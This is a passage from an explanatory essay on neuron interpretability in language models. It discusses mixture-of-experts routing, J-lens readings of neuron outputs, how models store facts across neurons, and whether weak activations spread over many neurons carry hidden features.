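*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether this makes neurons look cleaner. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons' strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only when the researchers measured them on the tokens the router had sent to their expert. The researchers then grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method that doesn't use the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those two models therefore comes from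 sorting the tokens beforehand.

They haven't run this test on Goodfire's model, and they note that its router depends much less on which token it is handling. The objection also doesn't apply to Qwen3-32B, which has no router. For a mixture-of-experts model, one can also reply that a neuron never processes the tokens sent to other experts, so how it would respond to them doesn't affect the model. But if neurons are clean because the router sorts tokens, we shouldn't expect equally clean neurons in models without a router.

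### What does a neuron add to the residual stream?

A study by Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) comes closest to testing the prediction directly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines both what makes each neuron fire and what it contributes to the model's output. That contribution is fairly definite because a neuron always adds the same output vector, multiplied by its activation. *Part 2* compares a neuron to a steering vector (a vector that researchers add to the residual stream to push a model towards a topic or behaviour), but the context determines when the model adds the neuron's vector.

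To read an output vector, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which other Anthropic researchers had developed. As Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *No Space Like J-Space*, the lens measures how changes to the residual stream at a given layer affect the model's eventual outputs, averaged over a wide variety of contexts. The result is a vector vₜ for each token t in the vocabulary. A neuron with output vector w then pushes the model towards token t by roughly

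push towards t = activation × (vₜ · w)

The tokens with the largest values show which concept the neuron adds. A negative activation reverses all the signs, so a neuron can add one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative.

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is an example of a neuron whose output is easier to understand than its input. It promotes "John" both when a prompt concerns a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. A list of the texts that activate it would make it look polysemantic, because passwords and the Bible have little to do with each other. An automatic description of when the neuron activates, of the kind that much earlier work relied on, doesn't mention John.

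This neuron also shows that gated neurons can have negative activations. Its activation is always negative when its gate is open, so it subtracts its output vector w from the residual stream. "John" therefore lies in the direction −w, and a researcher who interpreted w itself would be looking in the opposite direction.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Every later layer receives what a neuron adds, so if the output's meaning changed from layer to layer, it would make little sense to say that the neuron adds one concept.

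### Why 1% is a problem for small groups

The simplest small-group code predicts that neurons add unrelated concepts all the time. Suppose feature A uses neurons 1, 2 and 3, and each of these neurons also serves two other features:

| Neuron | Features it serves | What it adds when active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | ⅓ of each |
| 2 | A, D, E | ⅓ of each |
| 3 | A, F, G | ⅓ of each |
| All three together | | A at full strength, the other six at ⅓ |

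When A is present, all three neurons are active. Their contributions to A add up to 1, while each of the other six concepts receives only ⅓, which a threshold of ½ would remove. The code works, but each neuron adds three unrelated concepts in equal amounts whenever it is active. If most neurons worked like this, the J-lens should have shown mixtures in most cases.

The finding is therefore strong evidence against this kind of code among neurons whose output vectors are clearly readable with the lens, but weaker evidence in some other cases.

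A neuron might serve so many features that no single one stands out. In the theory section's triples, a neuron serves at most 85 features. If a neuron added 85 concepts equally, each would have a cosine of only about 0.11 with the output vector. The lens might then show nothing recognisable, rather than two unrelated concepts.

In the table above, each neuron adds a little of A directly, but the model might instead decode the group later. The three neurons could add three arbitrary vectors, and a neuron in a later layer could add A only when all three are present. It is inactive when only one or two of the vectors are present, so changing one vector usually has no effect through that neuron. If A occurs on one token in 100,000, averaging over ordinary contexts would dilute the effect about 100,000 times, so a lens built on averages would almost completely miss it.

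This possibility is most relevant in early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found their three neurons for "social security", because many later layers could decode such a group. The J-lens also seems to capture less in early layers. Mowshowitz reports that J-space, the part of the residual stream made up of small combinations of the lens's vectors, grows through the layers until just before the end. The "John" neuron, however, is in layer 28 of 32, with few layers left before the output.

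Anthropic's researchers designed the lens to find concepts that a model can put into words. According to Mowshowitz, removing J-space wiped out some abilities that require abstraction, such as translation, but left most of the model's abilities intact. Much of what the model does therefore doesn't depend on the concepts the lens finds. If a neuron contributed both "John" and something grammatical that has no word of its own, the lens could show only "John".

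### One output, several contexts

The "John" neuron responds to unrelated texts, but it isn't mixed by the Anthropic study's standard. The three studies can give different results for the same neuron because they count different things. The table shows how each study might classify four hypothetical neurons.

| Neuron | One main job per pole? | Modes | Adds two unrelated concepts at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
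| Active on password tools and on Gospels, adds "John" both times | Yes, if predicting "John" is a job | Perhaps two, driven by different neurons | No |
| Adds "Paris" when positive and "sodium" when negative | Yes | Probably two | No |
| Active on "prime factors" and "International Covenant", adds a little of each | No | Probably two | Yes |
| Usually adds "Paris", but also serves 19 very rare features that a later layer decodes | Yes, if the audit misses the rare ones | One dominant | No, as far as the lens shows |

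Only the third neuron fails all three tests. The others can be common even if all the published figures are right.

When the "John" neuron is active, other parts of the model have to determine which John the text refers to. If the topic is passwords, neurons that respond to security software are presumably also active, and they make "the Ripper" a likely continuation. If the topic is the Bible, different neurons make "the Apostle" or "the Evangelist" likely. Tigges and colleagues examine how the model distinguishes a neuron's different meanings in this way, and give two case studies of the circuits involved.

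A concept such as "John the Evangelist" has a small-group code, as defined in the first section. A few neurons represent it, at least one of them also helps represent other concepts, and only the combination identifies it.

But the neurons don't have to be in superposition. The model may have one feature for "John" and another for the Bible, each with its own neuron, and combine them, as with the green circle. With 100 neurons for names and 100 for topics, a model could distinguish 10,000 combinations while every neuron had only one meaning.

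The combinations can still be confused with one another, like the features of a small-group code. If "John", "Peter", the Bible and computer security are all active on one token, you can't tell from those four activations which name belongs with which topic. Similarly, in the four-neuron code, when two features used all four neurons, all six features seemed to be present. The scheme works as long as a token rarely involves more than one name and one topic, just as superposition works as long as few features occur together.

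The main difference is what one can learn from a single neuron. "Adds John" correctly describes neuron 2760 in both contexts, and probably would in a third that nobody has checked. In an arbitrary small-group code, the contexts in which a neuron is active have nothing in common, so knowing two of them doesn't help to predict a third. Pythia's neuron 111, which is active on prime factors, covenants and German words, still looks like an example of such a code.

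### What counts as one concept?

Even "John" may not be a single concept. The program and the apostle share only a name, so one could say that the neuron mixes two unrelated concepts. The J-lens can't distinguish them with a single word, because its units are tokens and both are spelled "John". It would likewise treat a river bank and a bank that lends money as one concept. "The next word is John" is a good concept for a model that has to predict the next token, but it doesn't tell someone studying the model whether it is representing software or scripture.

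According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda finds Cammarata's standard too loose and thinks several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. He called the work interesting but said it didn't significantly change the big picture. In a passage of the essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata recommends treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with "a few grouped meanings". Cammarata thinks the meanings are together because they are similar in the network's computation. He also thinks polysemanticity often reflects the observer more than the neuron, and may only mean that nobody has found a good explanation yet.

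There is some truth in this, as the "boat" cases of the Titanic neuron show. But it also applies to neurons that seem to have one meaning, because an observer also decided that they have one meaning. And in one sense, the network must represent all the inputs that activate a neuron similarly. To open the neuron's gate, the residual stream has to point partly along its gate vector, so any two inputs that open it share at least that direction. This would be true even if the network had combined the two concepts at random.

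A stricter test would remove the neuron's gate and up directions from the residual stream and compare what is left for "diy" and "do it yourself". If the two are still much more similar than two random phrases, the network represents them as related independently of this neuron. If the similarity disappears, the neuron may be the only thing that connects them.

News reports often compare the 90% with the 1.7% of GPT-2 XL neurons that OpenAI's explanations captured well in 2023, but Mowshowitz points out that the two figures measure different things. The older figure depends on how well a short explanation predicts a neuron's activations, and the newer one depends on whether researchers judge a pole to have one main job. A neuron that responds only to Colorado could still fail the older test if its explanation predicted correctly when it responds but not how strongly.

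The 1.7% and the 70% both describe the same 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, or a sample of them, so the whole difference must come from better tools, better explanations and a different standard. Only the rise from 70% to 90% could be due to newer models having cleaner neurons, and some of that rise may come from counting poles.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), an essay by a forum user, asks which texts Goodfire used. Researchers want to understand models partly to predict what they will do in untested situations, so it matters whether neurons keep the same roles on unusual text. The essay suggests trying gibberish, system prompts, malicious prompts, strange tokens known to confuse models, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. This is also a good way to look for rare modes, because a feature that appears once in a million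 tokens of ordinary text may appear constantly in the right kind of unusual text.

### A complete account of a neuron

Nanda has another objection, which would hold even if everyone agreed on what a concept is. He says it may be possible to explain some of what a neuron does, but it will be hard to guarantee that the explanation is complete. The Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron that recognises pointed objects, which together with another representation, such as one for socks, could be part of a plan to take over the world.

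The difficulty is real, even though the example is deliberately silly. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and a correct description of each neuron doesn't specify what the model does when two of them are active together. The "John" neuron's contribution leads to different continuations depending on which other neurons are active, but this case is harmless because the meaning of the combination follows from the meanings of its parts. Nanda worries about combinations whose meaning can't be worked out from their parts.

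*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports similar doubts from other researchers. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% don't necessarily contradict each other. Someone who knew the main function of every neuron in a model might still be unable to explain how the model solves an equation or refuses a request, because that requires knowing how the neurons interact. The circuits for subject-verb agreement and for the capital of Texas are explanations of this kind, but they cover a tiny part of what a language model can do.

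Cammarata expects this to become easier over time, because each neuron researchers understand limits what the neurons connected to it could be doing. He compares the process to a jigsaw puzzle or a crossword. But he told MIT Technology Review that some people have taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Inneratom-ai are preparing a labelling study to test the audit's figure of 90%. If several people label the same neurons independently, their disagreements will show how much the figure depends on what each person counts as one concept.

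## Are stored facts spread over many neurons?

A model may need hundreds of neurons to output a single fact, such as that the Colosseum is in Italy, even if each neuron adds only one concept at a time. Facts are the strongest candidate for a code spread over many neurons, because a large language model probably stores more facts than it has neurons and so can't have a separate neuron for each.

The mismatch could be very large. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, each with 12,288 weights (a gate vector, an up vector and an output vector of 4,096 numbers each). Picking one token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits. If every weight stored one bit, one neuron could hold about 720 one-token answers. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models store facts at an information-theoretically optimal rate.

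Facts therefore have to share neurons, but they could do so in a small-group code as well as in a broad one.

### The search for knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai et al., 2021) gave the first well-known answer, proposing that a few "knowledge neurons" express each fact in BERT, a language model that Google trained to fill in missing words. Dai and colleagues gave BERT sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the right word. Suppressing the neurons with the highest estimates lowered the probability that BERT gave the right word, and amplifying them raised it. These neurons also tended to be active on ordinary texts that express the same fact.

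These tests show that some neurons influence the model's recall of a fact, but that recall could depend on many more. Suppose suppressing four neurons lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 60% to 40%, and no other word rises above 10%. The model still answers "Dublin", so most of the support for that answer comes from elsewhere. Dai and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested facts only with fill-in-the-blank sentences and had hardly explored how knowledge neurons interact.

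A later re-examination, *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), called the idea an oversimplification at best. The same editing methods could also change how a model handled certain points of grammar, so they probably find neurons that help to choose a word, whether or not those neurons store a fact. For example, a neuron that favours the names of capital cities would score well when the answer is Dublin, without storing any fact about Ireland.

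Other researchers tried to locate facts by layer using causal tracing. They corrupted the model's representation of the subject, then restored the model's activations one place at a time to see where this brought back the right answer. The ROME method then changes the fact by rewriting the weights of an MLP layer at such a place. Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, an overview of this research, describes experiments suggesting that editing weights outside the place that tracing identifies can also change a fact. It adds that many of these local edits have incomplete or unintended effects.

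A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where a fact was stored. An edit can make a model output "The Colosseum is in France" by adding a signal for France that is stronger than the existing signal for Italy. This edit can be made in any layer that can add such a signal, and the original fact may still be intact elsewhere.

### How does a model look up an athlete's sport?

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, tried to explain neuron by neuron how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They gave the model prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They expected the model to store these facts in superposition because names, like compound words, rarely interfere with each other. The model never has to recognise Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth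 on the same token.

The team found that the steps are split fairly clearly between layers. Early attention layers bring "Michael" and "Jordan" together on the second token. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the combination into a vector from which a linear probe can read the sport, and later layers use that vector to answer.

This let the researchers narrow the problem to five MLP layers. Given the sum of the vectors for an athlete's first and last names, these layers alone produced the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. Guessing among three equally common sports would be right a third of the time. The five layers contain 51,200 neurons, or 34 for every athlete in the study, although the model also uses them for its other knowledge.

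A linear formula couldn't do the layers' job. Suppose Adam Smith and Will Driver played basketball, while Adam Driver and Will Smith played baseball. The vectors for the two basketball players add up to Adam + Smith + Will + Driver, and so do the vectors for the two baseball players. A linear score for "basketball" would therefore have the same total for both pairs, so it couldn't be positive for both basketball players and negative for both baseball players. Some neurons have to respond to a first name and a last name together.

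The lookup broke when the researchers interfered with the connections between the five layers. This counts against the simplest explanation, which is that many neurons each detect some of these combinations and add the right sport directly to the residual stream. With enough neurons, the correct contributions would outweigh the mistakes. But the layers would then do the same kind of work in parallel, and a later layer would hardly need the output of an earlier one.

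Alternatively, the first of these layers may scramble the names, as a hash function does. Adam Smith and Adam Driver start with similar vectors because they share a first name, and scrambling would make their vectors nearly unrelated. A later layer could then look up each athlete separately. In an extreme version, the neurons in between would represent nothing that a person could name and would only have to give each athlete a sufficiently distinctive pattern.

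The team ruled out some simple explanations but didn't find a full one. They couldn't trace the lookup to particular neurons, or even to one layer. Their best guess was that the early MLP layers work as a lookup table with little further structure. They recommended studying the vectors these layers produce instead of how the layers compute them.

Failing to find readable neurons doesn't prove that there are none, and the tools of 2023 were worse than today's. But the team also studied toy networks that memorised arbitrary labels for pairs of integers. These were no easier to interpret, even though the team knew all the data and could generate as much as they liked. Memorisation itself may be the problem, since nothing about the words "Michael" and "Jordan" suggests basketball, and a network has no obvious intermediate concept to compute before it recalls the sport.

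The lookup can be done in superposition, at least in a closely related toy task. *Computation in superposition: two handcrafted models* describes a network built by hand to tell valid pairs of first and last names from invalid ones in superposition. It then tests whether a trained network works the same way, and finds a partial match. This is evidence against the claim that training never finds superposition in such tasks, although a toy network with one job may use its neurons differently from a language model.

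### Adding up partial answers

To recall a fact, a model has to look up the name and also select the property that the prompt is about. Michael Jordan, for example, has a birthplace, a height and a former team as well as a sport. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that models select the property with several independent mechanisms, none sufficient by itself. Each mechanism boosts a different set of answers, and the right answer is the one they all boost.

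Take their example, "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) respond to the subject and promote things connected with the Colosseum, whether or not they are countries. Others respond to "country of" and promote many countries, whatever the subject. With made-up numbers, the contributions to three logits could look like this:

| Source | Italy | Rome | France |
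|---|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "Country of" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If Italy, Rome and France were the only possible answers, the first source alone would give Italy and Rome a probability of 47% each. The second would do the same for Italy and France. Together they would give Italy 79%.

The complete fact appears only in the sum of the two sources, although each source's contribution is easy to describe. Removing either source would make the model lose its clear preference for Italy, so a researcher who tried this might wrongly conclude that each source stores the complete fact.

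Shone and Dunlap traced how models recall facts by switching neurons off. To see what the neurons contribute, they used the J-lens, which translates a neuron's output vector into the tokens it promotes. They found that a model recalls a fact through several paths, and that they usually had to change many neurons before the model got the fact wrong. This contradicts the idea that a few knowledge neurons hold each fact.

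However, the number of neurons one has to change is an indirect measure of spread. Suppose 100 neurons each raise the logit of "Italy" by 0.1 relative to "France", for a total of 10, while the rest of the model favours "France" by 6. Italy leads by 4, so a researcher has to switch off 41 neurons to change the answer. If the rest of the model favoured "France" by 9, Italy would lead by only 1 and switching off 11 neurons would be enough, even though the fact would still be spread over 100.

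Having several paths raises the number too, because a researcher may have to disrupt every path that could produce the answer alone.

Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved in a fact generally represent concepts related to it. They conclude that facts are spread across neurons but still readable.

### Do contributions from different layers add up?

Neurons in different layers can support the same answer only if their outputs have much the same effect on whatever reads them. Suppose neurons in layers 10, 15 and 20 add 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, each in the direction that represents "Italy" in its own layer. If the direction is the same in all three layers, the residual stream contains "Italy" at a strength of 1.2 after layer 20, and a later layer can read the total with a single vector. If the three directions are perpendicular, a vector aligned with the last one misses the other two contributions.

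Several earlier studies had suggested that representations change from layer to layer. If so, neurons from different layers would be hard to interpret as contributing to one thing until someone worked out how each layer's directions correspond to those of the next.

Shone and Dunlap tested this by adding a neuron's output at a different layer. The output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, and they describe neurons as writing in an "approximately fixed basis". In the example above, the three contributions to "Italy" would then mostly add up.

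This is consistent with the first section's point that the axes of the residual stream have no special meaning. The direction for "Italy" can have non-zero entries in every coordinate, as long as it is much the same direction at layer 10 as at layer 20.

The finding also affects how to count the neurons that a feature uses. In the agreement circuit, "plural subject" had one to three prominent neurons in each of nine layers, which looks like a small group if one counts layer by layer. But if all 14 neurons push in about the same direction, one could equally say that they build up a single feature of the residual stream. In a model with more layers, three neurons per layer could add up to a hundred or more, even if the feature used only a tiny part of each layer.

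### A fact made of parts and a fact smeared over a layer

A fact can involve many neurons for two different reasons. The model may build it from many parts that each make sense alone, or it may spread one arbitrary pattern over neurons that mean nothing individually. Switching neurons off one at a time could give similar results in both cases, because no single neuron would matter much.

Linsefors doubts that MLP neurons use superposition, and thinks that language models can, without superposition, store more facts than they have neurons. One way they could do this is by composition. Suppose a model has to identify which of six countries a city is in, and has five neurons for attributes of cities. Each neuron adds 1 to the score of every country that fits its attribute.

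| Neuron | Portugal | Brazil | Angola | Spain | Colombia | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese-speaking | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spanish-speaking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In Europe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| In South America | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| In Africa | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

São Paulo activates "Portuguese-speaking" and "in South America", so Brazil scores 2, Portugal, Angola and Colombia score 1, and the other two score 0. These two neurons are enough to identify Brazil, though no neuron is specific to São Paulo or Brazil. With 100 cities in each country, the same five neurons would be enough for 600 facts. A real model might have 40 other neurons that also raise Brazil's score, because of its football, music or climate. The fact would then be spread over many neurons that are all easy to interpret.

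One objection is that the model still has to store the fact that São Paulo is Portuguese-speaking, and a similar fact for every other city.

But the model can store that information in a neuron's input weights, and it has far more weights than neurons. Suppose each city has its own random vector of 4,096 numbers, and a neuron should be active on some cities and inactive on the rest. A classic result about linear classifiers is that suitable weights usually exist, however the cities are divided, for up to about twice as many cities as dimensions, or about 8,000 here. Noise would lower this limit in practice, but one neuron with a single meaning could still correctly sort thousands of cities into Portuguese-speaking and not, even if the division followed no pattern.

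With more cities than dimensions, the cities' vectors would be in superposition, which fits Linsefors's view of the residual stream.

The scheme works only if each city already has a suitable vector. Adding two name vectors doesn't produce one, as the example of Adam Smith and Will Driver showed, so something must first combine the separate words into a distinctive vector. The Google DeepMind team attributed this step to the early MLP layers but couldn't explain it.

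A smeared memory works differently. Suppose four neurons have an activation of 1 or −1 for each of four athletes, in patterns that are perpendicular to one another but otherwise arbitrary. Basketball is labelled 1 and baseball −1. Each neuron's output weight is the average, over the four athletes, of its activation times the athlete's label. The table shows how much each neuron then pushes towards basketball.

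| Neuron | Adams (basketball) | Baker (basketball) | Clark (basketball) | Davis (baseball) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The sum gives the correct answer for every athlete, even though each neuron pushes the wrong way for one of them. Individual neurons are even less informative in a larger memory. With 300 athletes, 3,000 neurons and random patterns, each neuron would push the right way for only about 52% of the athletes, while the sum would be right for about 99.9%. Someone looking at one neuron would find an arbitrary list of athletes with almost no connection to any sport.

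Researchers call a network that stores associations in this way a Hebbian memory. Hazy Research builds MLPs that store facts using a formula instead of training, so the group knows exactly how the facts are stored. It also reports that the method can edit facts in a transformer without retraining. In the small memory above, adding half of Davis's activation to each neuron's output weight makes Davis a basketball player and leaves the other three unchanged. Someone who knows the formula can therefore easily change a fact that can't be read from single neurons. Nobody has such a formula for a fact that a language model learned in ordinary training.

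### Which kind do language models use?

The related concepts that Shone and Dunlap found favour composition. Part of that result would follow under either account, because a neuron whose removal makes "Italy" less likely will often push towards "Italy", and the J-lens will show some of that push. But if the memory were smeared over many neurons, each output vector would point only slightly towards "Italy", and the lens should mostly show unrelated words or nothing recognisable. Related concepts would be stronger evidence for composition if they appeared in neurons that affect the answer only through later neurons, because those neurons need not promote the answer themselves.

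The mistakes a damaged model makes also help show how it stores facts. If facts are composed, removing the "Portuguese-speaking" neuron should make Brazil and Colombia equally likely answers for São Paulo, and it should affect every other Portuguese-speaking city in a similar way. If each fact is instead spread over many neurons, removing some of them should cause largely unrelated errors. The Dallas question fits composition, because when the neurons for Dallas and Texas were removed from the model that Arora and colleagues studied, Oklahoma, a neighbouring state, became a candidate.

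Experiments with the J-lens support the same conclusion. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's researchers replaced the concept "France" with "China" inside a model, and its answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match. The model evidently used one representation of the country for all four answers. This is easier to explain if a fact is a combination of reusable parts than if each fact has its own pattern.

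But Dallas, France and the Colosseum are famous and connected to many other things a model knows. A minor athlete may appear in the training data only a few times, with little to remember except their sport. Canary strings are an extreme case. They are random sequences of characters that researchers put into datasets so that they can later check whether a model has trained on them. Some models can recite these strings, even though no related concept could help them do so. These models must have some way of memorising arbitrary sequences, and it may well be spread over many neurons.

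The studies also looked at different parts of the process. Google DeepMind's team could not explain how layers 2 to 6 of Pythia 2.8B identify the person a name refers to. Shone and Dunlap's lens probably reveals less about such early layers. The lookup could be spread over many neurons even if the later steps use readable ones. Tracing the 1,500 athletes again in a current model, separating famous from obscure ones, would show whether readable neurons become scarce in the early layers, for obscure names, or both.

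## Could features hide in the weak activity of many neurons?

If a model spreads some memories across many neurons in a layer, each only weakly active, most studies of neurons would miss them, because those studies start from the texts that activate a neuron most strongly.

Suppose Arabic text raises the activation of each of 300 neurons by 0.05. Each neuron's output vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with the direction that represents Arabic in the residual stream. Together the neurons add 300 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 3 in that direction, as much as a single neuron with an activation of 3 whose output vector points in exactly that direction. But a researcher who lists the texts on which one of these neurons is most active, at around 5, will not see the effect of Arabic, because an increase from 5 to 5.05 is too small to notice. The neuron could have one clear main function and still help to represent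 Arabic, along with thousands of other features.

### An activation function that punishes spreading

Researchers at Anthropic ran into this problem in 2022, when they tried to build a language model without superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the nonlinear function in the MLP layers. The usual function, GELU, multiplies each neuron's input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that input. Their replacement, SoLU, uses a number that depends on the whole layer:

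SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + …)

A neuron with a large input therefore suppresses the others. Used alone, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but models using it performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller.

Adding a LayerNorm after SoLU removed this penalty. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the layer's activations from each one and divides the result by their standard deviation. The researchers had hoped it would fix the scale of the activations and make training easier. They later suspected that it also let features through in small activations. The table shows how this could happen in a layer of 1,000 neurons.

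| Input to the layer | After SoLU | After SoLU and LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron at 10, the rest at 0 | 9.57 | 31.6 |
| 100 neurons at 1, the rest at 0 | 0.002 each | 3.0 each |
| One neuron at 10, 100 at 1, the rest at 0 | 9.50 and 0.0001 each | 31.6 and −0.03 each |

The first two inputs are vectors of the same length. SoLU barely changes the concentrated one and shrinks the spread-out one more than 400-fold, but LayerNorm then rescales both to the same length. In the third case, the strong neuron sets the scale, so the pattern on the other 100 nearly disappears. A broad feature can therefore pass through both steps whenever no concentrated feature is active. Researchers who look at the activations before LayerNorm, as Elhage and colleagues did, will see only tiny values for such a feature.

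Three of the researchers judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly, and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the interpretable share from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer models, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without it, a difference of about five neurons out of 60 that could easily be chance.

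The researchers then looked for hidden features directly. One of them sorted about 1,000 examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially before parts of the body. After LayerNorm, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be on unrelated text. The check was informal and not blinded, but the effect was large. This result fits superposition, although the hidden features could be on small groups of neurons or on hundreds.

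In a note added later, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations. Neurons that look clean when strongly active may not be clean in general, especially if the researchers designed the model to make strong activations clean.

Gated neurons in current models have no LayerNorm between the activation and the output vector, so nothing enlarges a weak pattern in this way. Weak activations can still add up, as in the Arabic example, and researchers can test whether they matter by removing them.

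### Removing the weak activations

Tigges and colleagues did this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. According to its model card, *Qwen3.6 35B A3B GGUF*, the model has 40 layers, each with 256 experts of 512 neurons. The router sends each token to eight of these experts, and a ninth, shared expert processes every token. As inneratom-ai explain, the Goodfire test ranked the 4,096 neurons of the eight chosen experts by activation strength, separately for each layer and token. It kept the strongest 320 and set the rest to zero. This 92.2% cut, mentioned in the first section, raised the loss by 2.9%.

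In the Arabic example, a cut like this would keep about 23 of the 300 neurons if Arabic had little influence on which ones ranked highest. The combined contribution would fall from 3 to 0.23. If the model represented most of its common features this way, the cut should have made it far worse at predicting text, but it didn't. This is good evidence against the strongest form of the worry, at least for the routed experts.

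Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above their 97th percentile or below their 3rd, which is about 6% of the time. If the percentiles refer to the tokens a neuron processes, an average of about 246 of the 4,096 routed neurons in a layer are in their influential range at any time.

However, the cut left the shared expert alone, and this changes the count considerably:

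| Neurons | Active per layer | Kept per layer | Kept in all 40 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight routed experts | 4,096 | 320 | 12,800 |
| Shared expert | 512 | 512 | 20,480 |
| Total | 4,608 | 832 | 33,280 |

The model therefore kept 18% of its active neurons, and more than 60% of those were in the shared expert. A weak code spread across many neurons in that expert would have remained intact.

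The shared expert does seem to matter more per neuron. In *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution*, Park, Gu and colleagues (2026) made similar cuts in eight mixture-of-experts models. Two large Qwen3.5 models kept 95% of their average score on five benchmarks with less than 2% of the active routed neurons, but only if the shared expert stayed whole. Accuracy fell sooner when the researchers pruned the shared expert too.

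Even so, most of the shared expert's weak activity may be unnecessary. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons of Goodfire's model together, keeping only the top 12% raised the loss by 2.9%. This left about 22,000 neurons per token, fewer than the original cut kept.

### How much can a 2.9% rise in loss hide?

The 2.9% rise in loss can be expressed as a change in model size. In the experiments with SoLU, a change of 0.01 in the loss was equivalent to changing the number of parameters by roughly 5%. If Qwen's loss is about 2 per token, a 2.9% rise is 0.058, which at that rate is like making the model about a quarter smaller. The rate comes from older models and may not apply to Qwen, but it suggests that the weak activations contribute something. The loss might rise less in a model trained without them, since the model could adapt.

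An average can also hide the loss of a whole ability. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the one-layer model's training text. Suppose it makes up the same share of the text used to test Qwen, and the cut raises the loss on every Arabic token by 5, which makes the right token about 150 times less likely. The average loss rises by only 0.0065, or 0.3%. The model could become useless in Arabic and seven equally common languages, and the total rise would still be within the 2.9%. For an ability that matters on one token in 100,000, the same damage raises the average by 0.00005, so the model could lose more than 1,000 such abilities within the 2.9%.

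This concern is more than theoretical, because Tigges and colleagues had to use what they call "double-negative" activations to restore the model's reasoning, even though loss had risen only slightly. The name presumably refers to cases in which a gated neuron's gate and up inputs are both negative, so that their product is positive. These activations are usually weak because SiLU barely dips below zero, so a cut based on strength would tend to remove them.

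The neuron for "again" in the first section had its clearest effect through weak activations. So a weak activation can be one neuron serving a specific function, and isn't necessarily part of a code spread across many neurons.

Reasoning is also more vulnerable to small errors than ordinary prediction, because the model has to build on what it has already written. If a cut caused one fatal mistake per 10,000 tokens, the average loss would hardly change, but the cut would spoil about 1% of 100-token answers and 63% of answers that need 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

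This also limits what benchmarks can show. Park and colleagues found that models could lose between 26.5% and 90.8% of the activations in their active experts and keep 95% of their average score, and larger models could generally lose more. But all five tests have short answers, and none requires long reasoning. The average can also hide a large drop on one test. If four scores stay at 80 and the fifth falls from 80 to 60, the average is still 95% of the original.

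In another experiment, the effect of removing neurons depended heavily on which ones were removed. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranked the routed neurons of six models by their importance to particular kinds of task, such as coding or mathematics. Setting the top 10% for coding to zero in every layer reduced scores on two coding tests to at most 0.40%. Removing the same number of low-ranked neurons left scores on the coding and mathematics tests within five percentage points of the original.

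If coding ability depended on a representation spread evenly over all the routed neurons, removing any tenth of them should have harmed it about equally. The result rules that out, but not a representation spread over hundreds or thousands of neurons, because a tenth of a layer is a very large group. The experiment also removed the same neurons on every token. Goodfire's cut does less damage to specialised abilities, because it keeps a usually inactive neuron whenever that neuron becomes strongly active.

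Researchers would have to test abilities separately, including rare ones, to find out which depend on weak activity. The unusual texts that testingthewaters suggests for checking neuron descriptions would also be useful for this.

### A feature can be broad without being weak

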